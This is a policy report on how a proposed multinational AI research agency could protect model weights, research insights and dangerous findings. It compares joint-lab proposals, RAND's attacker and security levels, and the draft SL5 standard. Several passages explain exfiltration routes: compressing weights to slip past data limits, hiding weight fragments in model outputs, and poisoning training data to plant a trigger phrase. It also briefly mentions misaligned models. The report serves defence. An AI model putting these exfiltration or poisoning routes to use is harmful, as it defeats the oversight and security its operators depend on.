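# Security and Publication Rules for a Multinational AI Research Agency

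## What a multinational AI research agency would be

A multinational AI research agency is a proposed laboratory in which several governments would build advanced AI together, under their joint ownership and oversight. No such agency exists as of December 2026, but researchers and policy institutes have published at least half a dozen designs for one since 2023. The laboratory would hold things that the world's best-resourced intelligence services would want to steal, so it would need security good enough to stop them. Its scientists would also keep producing results, most of them harmless but a few useful to someone planning mass murder, so it would need rules for what to publish, what to share only with the participating governments, and what to keep inside. This report covers how to set up the security and the rules, and what evidence there is that they would work. That evidence is indirect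 and comes from the proposals themselves, AI security standards, nuclear and biological research, and recent decisions by AI companies and governments.

People want a joint laboratory for different reasons. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that mid-sized countries can't sustain the cost of advanced AI alone, but a group of them could. When they wrote, the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%, and they projected that one leading training run would cost about $6.6 billion by 2028. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want to end an arms race between the two superpowers by giving both the same models at the same time. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, think that advanced AI could cause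 human extinction and that only one closely monitored laboratory should build it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) A laboratory's aim affects its secrecy rules because it determines who counts as an outsider.

### What there is to keep secret

Much of an AI laboratory's value is in the files that hold its model weights. These are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model works. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards without paying for the work behind it. How much a theft would matter depends on what the model can do. A dangerous capability is one that could help cause mass harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into the systems that run a power grid.

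A multinational AI research agency would probably borrow the system governments already use to keep secrets. Classification is an official decision that information needs protection, at a level that depends on how much damage its disclosure would do. A clearance is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person still sees only what their job requires. Compartments, which are closed groups of people and computer systems dedicated to one subject, enforce this rule. For example, an engineer with a top secret clearance who maintains the agency's chips couldn't open the biology team's test results.

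Besides deciding who may look at something, the agency would have to choose one of three outcomes for each finished result. An open result goes to everybody, a members-only result goes only to the participating governments, and a withheld result stays inside the agency.

Hausenloy and colleagues want the laboratory to vet its research before sharing it with other researchers, including those from the signatory countries whose governments fund the laboratory. Suppose, for example, that the staff, while trying to make AI safer, find a way to get the same performance out of a much smaller opaque model. Anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest existing models and produce something far more capable.

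### The designs compared

MAGIC is the strictest design. Signatory states would stop anyone but MAGIC from training models above a set amount of computing power, which Hausenloy and colleagues put at 10²⁴ operations in 2023. The leading companies' models passed that limit long ago, so the ban would now mean halting or taking over work already under way. The laboratory's sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks. Its scientists would work in compartments, undergo strict background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and sign non-disclosure agreements with penalties that include prison. They would also promise not to do similar work after leaving. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) sums up the approach as "national-security grade standards" and adds regular vulnerability testing.

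The historical support for this is weaker than it looks. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. The US military kept the project's nature secret from newspapers and the public, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But an AI agency would mainly need to keep secrets from rival intelligence services, and the Soviet Union got details of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team.

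In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, use a precedent from biology instead. They draw lessons on operating protocols and decision-making from the Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, the highest containment class for dangerous pathogens. They also consider how to protect research parameters from leaks, and what the joint laboratory should do if it detects a threat to global security. In an earlier paper from the same institute, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues propose making the joint laboratory the only place where anyone may develop very high-risk AI.

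The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, an early-2025 European blueprint for an institution costing €30–35 billion over three years, starts from the opposite default. Staff would routinely share information, and withholding it without a clear security reason could end a research programme. The institution would release its models openly at first. Once open release became too risky, it would license the weights only to qualified firms. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and let customers use the models on terms set by the institution. Sensitive research would go into an upper security tier, and only full members could use the resulting models.

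Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most specific of the designs, though the research group presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founding members would be the Five Eyes (the intelligence-sharing alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus four countries that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The US would hold 52% of the votes. Releasing model weights would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the US and at least five other founders would have to agree.

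| Proposal | Members | Main security idea | What leaves the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state that signs | Sealed site, isolated networks, compartments | Research after vetting; economic and scientific benefits for all signatories |
| CERN for AI, by the Centre for Future Generations | EU and EEA states, the UK, Switzerland, Canada; partial members later | A separate tier for sensitive work | Open models at first, then licences, then access without the weights |
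| Bridge-power partnership, by Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized AI countries, without the US or China | Little reliance on foreign-owned computing | Findings for members; form of model release left to the founders |
| International AGI project, by Forethought | Five Eyes and four chip-supply countries at first | Encrypted weights, with a part for each founding member | Weights only by a double two-thirds vote |
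| Joint US-China lab, by Goldstein and Salib | The US and China | Free exchange between the two | One version of the same base model for each country |

All five designs cover who gets the models. Together they give quite a lot of advice on voting shares but almost none on what to do with a finished paper. Hausenloy and colleagues call for vetting without saying who would do it or what test they would use. Abecassis and colleagues suggest only that the partnership could regularly share findings among its members. Goldstein and Salib don't discuss publication at all. The Centre for Future Generations goes further with its presumption of openness, but somebody would still have to decide on the exceptions.

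### How membership changes the security problem

A laboratory of close allies would be the smallest change to existing practice. Forethought chose the Five Eyes partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a similar option, a US-led partnership of allied governments and private companies. The main threat to such a laboratory comes from states outside the group, but its security system would have to guard against the host country as well as foreign spies. Forethought's plan puts half of the data centres in the US, and it takes seriously the possibility that the US would seize control of them once AGI existed and continue alone. The plan therefore splits the model weights so that nobody could decrypt them without two-thirds of the founding members, if engineers can make that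 work, and gives the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches.

If the US is not a member, it becomes one of the outsiders. Abecassis and colleagues advise their partnership to minimise its use of computing power located in non-member states or owned by foreign companies, since a foreign provider could plant vulnerabilities or cut off access in a crisis. They concede in a note that computing power in practice means American-made chips. The members would therefore be keeping secrets from a frontier power while relying on its hardware. This might be tolerable, because buying a chip is less risky than renting a data centre, but a US-led project would not have this dependence.

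A laboratory shared by two rivals is a stranger case, because most security rules exist to keep knowledge from the other side, and the plan by Goldstein and Salib is meant to share it. Leaks are a problem between competing companies, they write, but between rival states that need to advance together, "leaks are a feature". Washington and Beijing would instead fear cheating, since either could build a better model at home and bring its second-best work to the joint laboratory. Goldstein and Salib would have both governments channel their AI investments into the joint project so that it stays ahead of everything else, but neither could be sure that the other wasn't diverting money and talent to a secret programme. They also don't discuss keeping third parties out, which would be difficult because guards and vetting officers answer to some government, and it's hard to picture either superpower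 accepting the other's.

MAGIC would be open to nearly every country, so its members would include the states whose intelligence services the laboratory most needs to resist. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that inclusion may trade off directly against security. They propose that many countries join the ban on outside development while few people take part in the most advanced research. They think states would still join without access to that research, in return for economic benefits and greater safety. Perhaps they would, but each government would have to give up its own frontier AI and trust a laboratory whose work it can't see.

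The value of sharing a result only with members also depends on who the members are. If they are nine allied governments, the result stays hidden from most of the world, including the states the founders worry about. In a joint US-China laboratory, it would go to the two countries with the greatest capacity to use it. If nearly every state belonged, sharing a result with members would come close to publishing it, so the agency would have few options between full release and withholding. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a single state faces few internal constraints if it wants to restrict access for its own advantage, whereas members with differing interests would find it harder to sustain a blanket policy of withholding. They count this as a benefit, but it could be a drawback when a result is dangerous.

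### Where the CERN comparison breaks down

Supporters of a joint laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, has used the comparison, and the Centre for Future Generations based its blueprint on it. CERN is a reasonable model for sharing costs. Its member states pay in proportion to their means for machines that none of them would build alone, and countries can take part at different levels.

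CERN's rules on secrecy are nearly the opposite of what these proposals need. Article II of its 1953 founding convention bars it from work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. An AI agency under the same article could choose only one of the three outcomes. The military clause is just as awkward, because Abecassis and colleagues name CERN as a precedent but list stronger military capabilities for members among the benefits of their partnership.

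CERN can be open partly because nobody can carry off the 27-kilometre Large Hadron Collider. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as an example of control through physical concentration, because the collider is in one place and anyone who wants to use it has to go through CERN. An AI model is computer code, which, as Goldstein and Salib stress, people can copy endlessly for free. They treat this as good news because it makes sharing between two partners so easy, but it makes theft equally easy. An AI agency could bring all its chips and researchers to one site and still quickly lose control of its main product if someone copied the model.

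The phrase has also come to cover too many things. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, was not sure about continuing to use it, because projects under that name could differ in how far they replace private AI development, the order of their steps, and how they commercialise the results. He slightly preferred it to the rival label, "Manhattan Project for AI", which is equally vague. Forethought takes as its model Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that the US and its partners set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Intelsat is a better guide to weighted voting and investment shares than to secrecy. The biosafety laboratories that Cass-Beggs and colleagues chose are probably the closest match on containment, since they too hold something that could do enormous damage if it got out. The match is only partial, because those laboratories do not have to stop foreign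 governments from downloading what they hold.

### Where governments stand

During 2026, governments have moved towards common rules for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), but not towards building it together. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would check laboratories run by others rather than do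 its own AI research.

The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

Three of those six, the UK, France and Japan, joined the next effort, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). According to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to reporting and early warning of serious incidents, and to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations. The US and China did not sign this declaration either.

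Of the proposed designs, the pattern of signatures best fits a coalition of middle powers. Six of the nine founding members in Forethought's plan signed at least one of the two texts, but the US, which would hold most of the votes and half of the data centres, signed neither. A joint US-China laboratory looks even further off. The signatories resemble the coalition that Abecassis and colleagues have in mind, and common testing methods and a habit of reporting incidents to each other would be useful if they ever built something together. Neither text includes a commitment of money, chips or a site for such a project.

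## What the agency must protect, and from whom

The agency needs to list what it holds and identify who would try to take it before it can choose guards, locks or publication rules. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, sorts an AI company's trade secrets into models, algorithms, training data and hardware. A laboratory owned by governments would also hold findings about dangerous capabilities, details of unfixed software flaws, and secrets lent by its members. The agency should ask what a thief could do with each of these and whether the agency could repair the damage.

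### What there is to lose

A leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes, by Toner's estimate, and cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The American research organisation RAND (2024) concluded that to use the model, a thief who had the file would need only its architecture (its basic design), which the thief might work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which costs far less than training. The developer could neither see how the thief used the model nor recall the copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly. A stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it, but one that can help design a pathogen will still be able to do so when it is three generations old.

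Outsiders can also copy some of a model's capabilities without breaking in, by training a weaker model on its answers. This is called distillation. Toner cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used over 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to do this. She thinks distillation speeds up parts of a rival's work but can't reproduce a whole model. An agency that sold access to its models, as the Centre for Future Generations proposes, would face the same problem.

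Algorithmic insights are worth most to a thief who can already build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole the idea before it was published would have had no new model to run, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. A state with its own data centres could use a better training recipe at once, whereas a terrorist group could do little except sell it. The exceptions are techniques for improving a finished model, some of which a small team could apply to a publicly available one. The agency can't undo the theft of an idea, though the thief's advantage ends when others find the idea for themselves, which might take weeks or years. Toner notes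 one such theft in 2023, when an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology.

A stolen finding about a dangerous capability can do harm even if the thief never gets access to the model. If the agency's biologists established which part of making a weapon a model helps with most, anyone who read their report would learn where to concentrate. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes new safeguards against misuse for biological and other weapons, but omits details of the threats the company had prioritised so as not to encourage attempts. After a leak, the agency could tighten the safeguards on models it controlled, but not on copies in other hands. Yet it could not withhold all such findings, because governments need them to prepare. Toner thinks test results on cyber, biological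 and nuclear abilities are well suited to direct disclosure to the government.

The agency's models would also find flaws in other people's software, including zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a zero-day. They also cite an earlier RAND estimate that, on average, 6.9 years pass between an exploit developer discovering a zero-day and somebody else publicly disclosing it. A thief who got the agency's list of zero-days could therefore use it for years against hospitals, power companies or the members' own ministries. The agency could repair much of this damage by telling the makers, who could then write patches, but it would have to notice the theft first, and many organisations are slow to install patches.

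According to the US Justice Department's *Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Selling Stolen Trade Secrets to Russian Broker*, Peter Williams stole at least eight components of hacking tools over three years from his employer, which meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies. He sold them to a broker that advertises itself as a supplier to the Russian government, among others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reports a price of up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and a sentence of 87 months.

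Much training data comes from public web pages or commercial sellers, so a rival would gain little by stealing it. The valuable part is material that people wrote or graded for training. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies data to leading American AI developers, and Toner judges that much of it could help train advanced models. The agency could eventually replace data of that kind with something better, but if members had given it medical records to train on, new data could not undo the harm a leak would do to patients.

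Members would bring other secrets. Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon requires someone who knows the right answers, and testing it against power-grid software shows where the grid is weak. Some members might also contribute chip designs. In January 2026 Linwei Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act, for taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. Toner adds that a stolen chip design is of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. A stolen list of grid weaknesses would be useful immediately. The member that lost it could eventually fix the weaknesses, but no member could take back a stolen weapon design. A government that has lost one secret through the agency will probably stop sharing others with it.

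### Five classes of attacker

RAND classifies attackers by the resources behind a single operation. Its operational capacity scale runs from OC1 to OC5, and each class can do everything the classes below it can.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable all-rounder | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
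| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and break-in specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top few priorities |

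The agency should plan for OC5. Even if a theft cost a rival state $1 billion, that would be less than a sixth of the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for one leading training run. States reserve operations of that size for a few targets, but a laboratory that held one of the world's best models would very likely be among them.

Companies have aimed lower. When Anthropic introduced its stricter protections in May 2025, it did not commit to stopping states that targeted it specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing, or insiders who worked for a state or could access the systems that process the weights. It expected testing to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm that the states and the other well-resourced groups could already do. A joint laboratory couldn't rely on that argument, because its members would be paying it to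 build something that most states lack.

An agency that could only just hold off a typical OC4 attack would probably lose its weights eventually, because the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each attempt on the agency had, say, a 5% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. There is still a reasonable case for stopping at OC4, since OC5 operations are rare and the defences against them are expensive, slow down research and are not guaranteed to work. RAND says only that its top security level, SL5, "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations, and it points out that US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security.

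Publicly known attacks are a poor guide to how often well-resourced states attack. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts also agreed much less about what the most capable attackers (OC4 and OC5) can do than about what the lower classes can do.

The agency wouldn't have to protect every file against OC5. Weights it meant to publish would need little secrecy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that an organisation may protect its weights and insights to different levels. The strongest protection should go to the weights of the best unreleased models, the findings that would help someone cause mass deaths, the list of unpatched flaws, the most dangerous secrets lent by members, and the few insights that would let a rival catch up. Protection against OC3 or OC4 would probably be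 enough for much of the remaining research.

### Protecting a file and protecting an idea

The size of the weights helps the defender. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. Suppose that the computers holding it can send out no more than 1 gigabyte (a billion bytes) a day in total. Copying the whole file over the network would then take

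2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 2,000 days,

or about five and a half years. Anthropic was using preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. It hoped eventually to set them so low that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before somebody noticed.

Real files can be smaller than the two-byte rule suggests. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about 0.56 bytes per parameter. At that density, a one-trillion-parameter model would take about 560 days to copy. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, which would cut the 2,000 days to between 20 and 125 days.

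The effectiveness of a limit on outgoing data therefore depends on how well the agency monitors for theft. Brown and colleagues calculate the chance that a thief finishes unnoticed as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days the copying takes. If p is 1%, a thief has practically no chance of finishing unnoticed when the copying takes 2,000 days, a 28% chance when it takes 125 days, and an 82% chance when it takes 20 days. The agency would need a much tighter limit than 1 gigabyte a day or a much higher daily chance of detection than 1%, and probably both. It would also have to stop people from carrying the weights out on a disk, which no network limit can do.

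None of this protects an insight, because an insight is too small. A decisive one could fit in a two-kilobyte note of about 300 words, a billionth of the size of the 2-terabyte file. Under the same limit, the note could be sent out in less than a fifth of a second. A researcher could also remember the insight and carry it out without using the network. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025 said that even ideas as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

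Insights are also in more places than weights. The agency could keep its weights on a few guarded servers and let most staff use a model without being able to copy it. But the people who build a model have to know how it works, and what they know ends up in code, chat logs and slides, and on whiteboards. The agency's AI tools could spread that knowledge further, since a coding assistant with access to everything might show one team another team's secret methods.

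Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack in nine categories, ranging from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. They took 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on weights. They added the other six mainly because people can communicate an insight:

- Former employees take what they know with them.
- Spies steer a friendly conversation towards secret work.
- Someone watches or listens from outside the building.
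- Someone hides a recording device inside it.
- Someone reads a screen over a researcher's shoulder.
- Someone tampers with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

The researchers asked 20 specialists what each class of attacker could do and converted the answers to a five-point scale. The specialists thought that several methods were feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking employees, getting information from former staff, and tampering with outside software that the laboratory relies on. Such attacks succeed mostly because the defender has been careless, so an amateur could still steal an idea from an agency that had prepared for a billion-dollar operation.

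The panel of specialists worried most about human intelligence, meaning spying through people. This includes bribery, blackmail, seduction and training an agent to apply for a job, but the panel also stressed employees who accidentally give things away at conferences and social events. AI researchers are used to talking openly about their work and may not know which details are secret. The panel was small, and only one member listed AI research as a specialism, while three listed human intelligence attacks, so the ranking is informed opinion rather than measurement. It is still believable, because a person can give away an insight by saying very little.

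The specialists disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding against stray electronic signals. Most of those from intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money. An agency that expects OC5 attackers should probably listen to the intelligence specialists, who know more about what states do, but it should fix careless mistakes first. It can protect weights by concentrating on a few machines and monitoring what leaves them, but to protect insights it has to limit how many people know each one.

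### When a member government is the thief

RAND mostly assumes that a state attacker is a foreign country working in secret. But it warns that protecting model weights will be significantly harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home. A joint laboratory would have this problem with its host country, and a version of it with every other member, since all of them would supply staff and money and sit on its board.

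Governments spy on countries they are negotiating with, including friendly ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount how, in 2004, Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and hid listening devices in the cabinet room. The two countries were negotiating an oil treaty, and the eavesdropping gave Australia an unfair advantage in a deal worth billions of dollars. The members of an AI agency would bargain over votes, computing time and access to models, with at least as much at stake.

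A member government doesn't fit neatly on RAND's scale. The scale puts insiders in OC3 because they usually have good access but little money or expertise behind them. A member could combine an insider's access with the staff and budget of OC4 or OC5. If it could nominate staff openly, it wouldn't need to plant an agent among the job applicants. Another method on RAND's list is to gain financial leverage over an organisation through investments or grants, and a member that paid a fifth of the budget would have that leverage from the start.

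Theft would also be hard to define. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat an employee with legitimate access as an attacker if they pass an insight to someone unauthorised to have it. A scientist on loan from a national laboratory who tells the ministry at home about a colleague's unpublished method would fit that definition. The scientist might consider this ordinary loyalty, and the ministry might be entitled to some of the information.

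Members would probably be most tempted to misuse the agency's list of unpatched software flaws. A flaw in widely used software makes every member vulnerable, but a member that keeps quiet about it can also use it to attack others. One government's hackers could copy the list and use it against other countries, perhaps including partners, while its representatives found reasons to delay telling the software's maker. Similarly, a defence ministry could truthfully say that it needed the details of a dangerous biological finding to prepare vaccines, and its partners would struggle to check whether it was using them for anything else.

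A member could follow the rules itself and still send someone who breaks them. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, reports that Williams, an Australian, had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he joined the American company whose tools he sold. He did it for money, and his record with a close ally's intelligence service did not guarantee that he could be trusted. In a joint laboratory, every member would depend on the others' judgement of whom to trust.

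The members could respond together if an outsider stole from the agency, but if a member did it, the others might still need that member's money, its chips or the land under the data centres. They could expel the member, but it would keep everything it had already learned.

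## Securing the buildings, hardware and networks

The agency's site has to make theft difficult for its owners as well as outsiders. Since 2024, security engineers have worked out in some detail what such a site would need, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a working one that holds frontier AI.

### What the five levels promise

Most of this work uses the SL1 to SL5 scale, which RAND introduced in 2024. Each security level is defined by which attackers a system should stop. RAND also listed measures that a defender could use as benchmarks for each level.

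| Level | What the system should stop | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A competent professional |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Operations those agencies care about most |
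| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Some of those operations |

RAND says a system at one of the first four levels can "likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 the claim need only be plausible. That is fair, because defenders can't test a system against methods they have never seen. Governments that pay for SL5 should therefore expect a good argument that the site is safe, but not a guarantee.

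Later work has tried to turn the levels into specifications. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held a workshop on AI data centres, with talks scheduled on a RAND standard for SL3 and a draft standard for SL5 (NIST, 2026).

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of what SL5 would require. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wrote it with help from about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators. The task force wants leading laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

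The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1, is an overlay, a set of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. The overlay adds instructions for AI to 43 controls in ten families. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain commands, and the overlay applies it to operations on model weights and on the keys that protect them.

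The site would have an outer network, with no connection to the outside world, where researchers would work and AI agents would run experiments. Smaller "weight enclaves" inside this network would contain the machines that need direct access to the weights. Only code that had passed testing and been cryptographically signed could run in an enclave, and nobody could write and run code there interactively. Hardware on the boundary would enforce the limit on outgoing data, even if a thief had taken over every server inside. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing outgoing data by removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

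The rooms would follow the American rules for handling the most sensitive intelligence. They would have no windows, wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and the walls, floor and ceiling would form one continuous barrier. Visitors would enter through two interlocking doors, and two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present at all times. The racks that hold the best models would sit in metal enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, because a spy outside can learn something about a computation from the signals the equipment gives off.

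Much of this cannot be added once the site is running, and the draft concentrates on the controls that an organisation must plan years ahead. Shielding has to be included in the construction drawings. Chips take even longer, because the maker has to design security features into the silicon before production. Thiergart and colleagues want each chip to authenticate itself with a key installed at the factory, block the host computer from reading its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, and resist tampering. Current chips don't do all of this. Memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and chip makers' commercial security guarantees exclude physical attacks. An agency that bought standard chips would therefore get protection against hackers but not against someone in the building with tools.

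Some controls may also need a government's help. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough for SL5. They would prefer encryption devices that the US National Security Agency certifies for government use, and they would like access to the Pentagon's trusted chip factories for some components. An agency owned by governments would have an advantage here, but most of this help comes from the United States. The other members would depend on the US for it, even if the US had not joined the project.

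The draft omits most of the ordinary controls that any secret government system needs, though the task force plans to add them later. It doesn't specify how much data may leave an enclave. It has no controls aimed specifically at a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its developers'), although many defences against spies would also help with that. It doesn't settle how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, which a multinational agency would need to do from its first hire. The organisation's own security chief would certify the site, and the draft doesn't require an outside inspector, which the task force lists as an open question.

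### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a strategy for a smaller problem, which is securing sites that only run finished models to get answers from them (inference) and don't train them. RAND thinks such a site could reach SL5 with proven technology.

The engineers begin by removing whatever the site can do without. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) shows how. Comer, who is at RAND, and Young started from the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps involved in running a model, and cut every step and feature they could. They ended up with a special-purpose site with fixed software, no networking, few people and tight limits on what anyone could carry in. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young found that the usual approach, adding security controls to a general-purpose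 data centre, had "limited upside".

Next, the engineers divide what remains into separate zones. For example, one zone might receive questions, a second might run the model, and a third might send out the answers. A hacker who broke into the first zone would not find the model's weights there, and would need another way into the second zone to reach them.

They then join the zones with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so the sensor's side has nothing to send with. In the example, questions could pass from the first zone to the second, but nothing could travel back along the same link. A hacker who got malicious code into the model's zone couldn't use that link to watch what the code did or correct its mistakes. Because the sender never gets a confirmation, the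 system has to repeat messages or add extra data to repair errors.

The diode doesn't check what it carries, so the engineers also need strict rules for messages between zones. To verify these formally, they write down exactly what the rules and the code should do, then prove mathematically that they do it for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Proofs are slow and expensive for large programs, which is a good reason to remove features first. RAND calls the whole method "concept-to-circuit" because it applies the same security goals from the first sketch down to the hardware.

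The model's answers still have to leave its zone, and malicious code there could hide pieces of the weights in them. The outgoing diode would let those pieces through, so the site would still need to limit outgoing data and have someone check for theft. A proof also covers only what the engineers wrote into it, and they are unlikely to have included the possibility of a guard being bribed.

RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that fixed software and limited connections rule them out for most other uses. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility or plan could both defend frontier AI against the top states' priority operations and make full use of it. RAND's design partly answers this objection by giving up much of the use to defend the model. Nevo also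 recommended starting with small inference sites, which could train staff, expose mistakes cheaply, and house a model found to be dangerous only after training. That order would suit an agency too, because it could keep a finished model secure before it had a secure place to train one.

### When the site also trains models and houses researchers

To do much research, a laboratory must train models as well as run finished ones. Training conflicts with almost every simplification in RAND's design, because the weights change constantly, engineers keep rewriting the software, and enormous amounts of text and code have to come in from outside.

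An attacker could sabotage the model itself through the incoming data, for example by planting text on public websites that teaches it to misbehave when it meets a certain phrase. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a physically separate staging area, screening it automatically, and having people review what the screening flags. They also admit that no available method reliably catches a skilled attacker's material, so the agency could follow this part of the standard fully and still train a sabotaged model.

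Researchers would lose some of their freedom to experiment. They could try new code quickly on the outer network, but code that touched the weights would first need testing and a signature. This would be hardest on researchers who study a model's internal workings, since they need the weights and often don't know what they are looking for until they see it. Many of them do safety research, so the agency would have to take care that its security rules did not slow safety work more than other research.

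It is unclear how many people would have to live with such restrictions. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo said that SL5 wouldn't put the whole organisation in a sealed facility, because most work in a laboratory doesn't require reading the full weights. That is enough if the agency only wants to protect weights. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting ideas from the most capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and that some of these measures could take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues also say that the right building rules depend on whether the organisation fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also the theft of ideas and sabotage. A joint laboratory would probably fear all of these, so the restrictions would apply to a large part of the research staff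 rather than the small groups Nevo expects.

Stronger security costs more. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 sites would need tens of billions of dollars and proposes that governments own them and run them with private partners. The Centre for Future Generations budgeted €30–35 billion over three years for the entire institution it proposed. Nevo's figure presumably includes buildings and chips that the agency would have to buy anyway, and no good public estimate exists of the extra cost of security alone.

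### Where the companies stand

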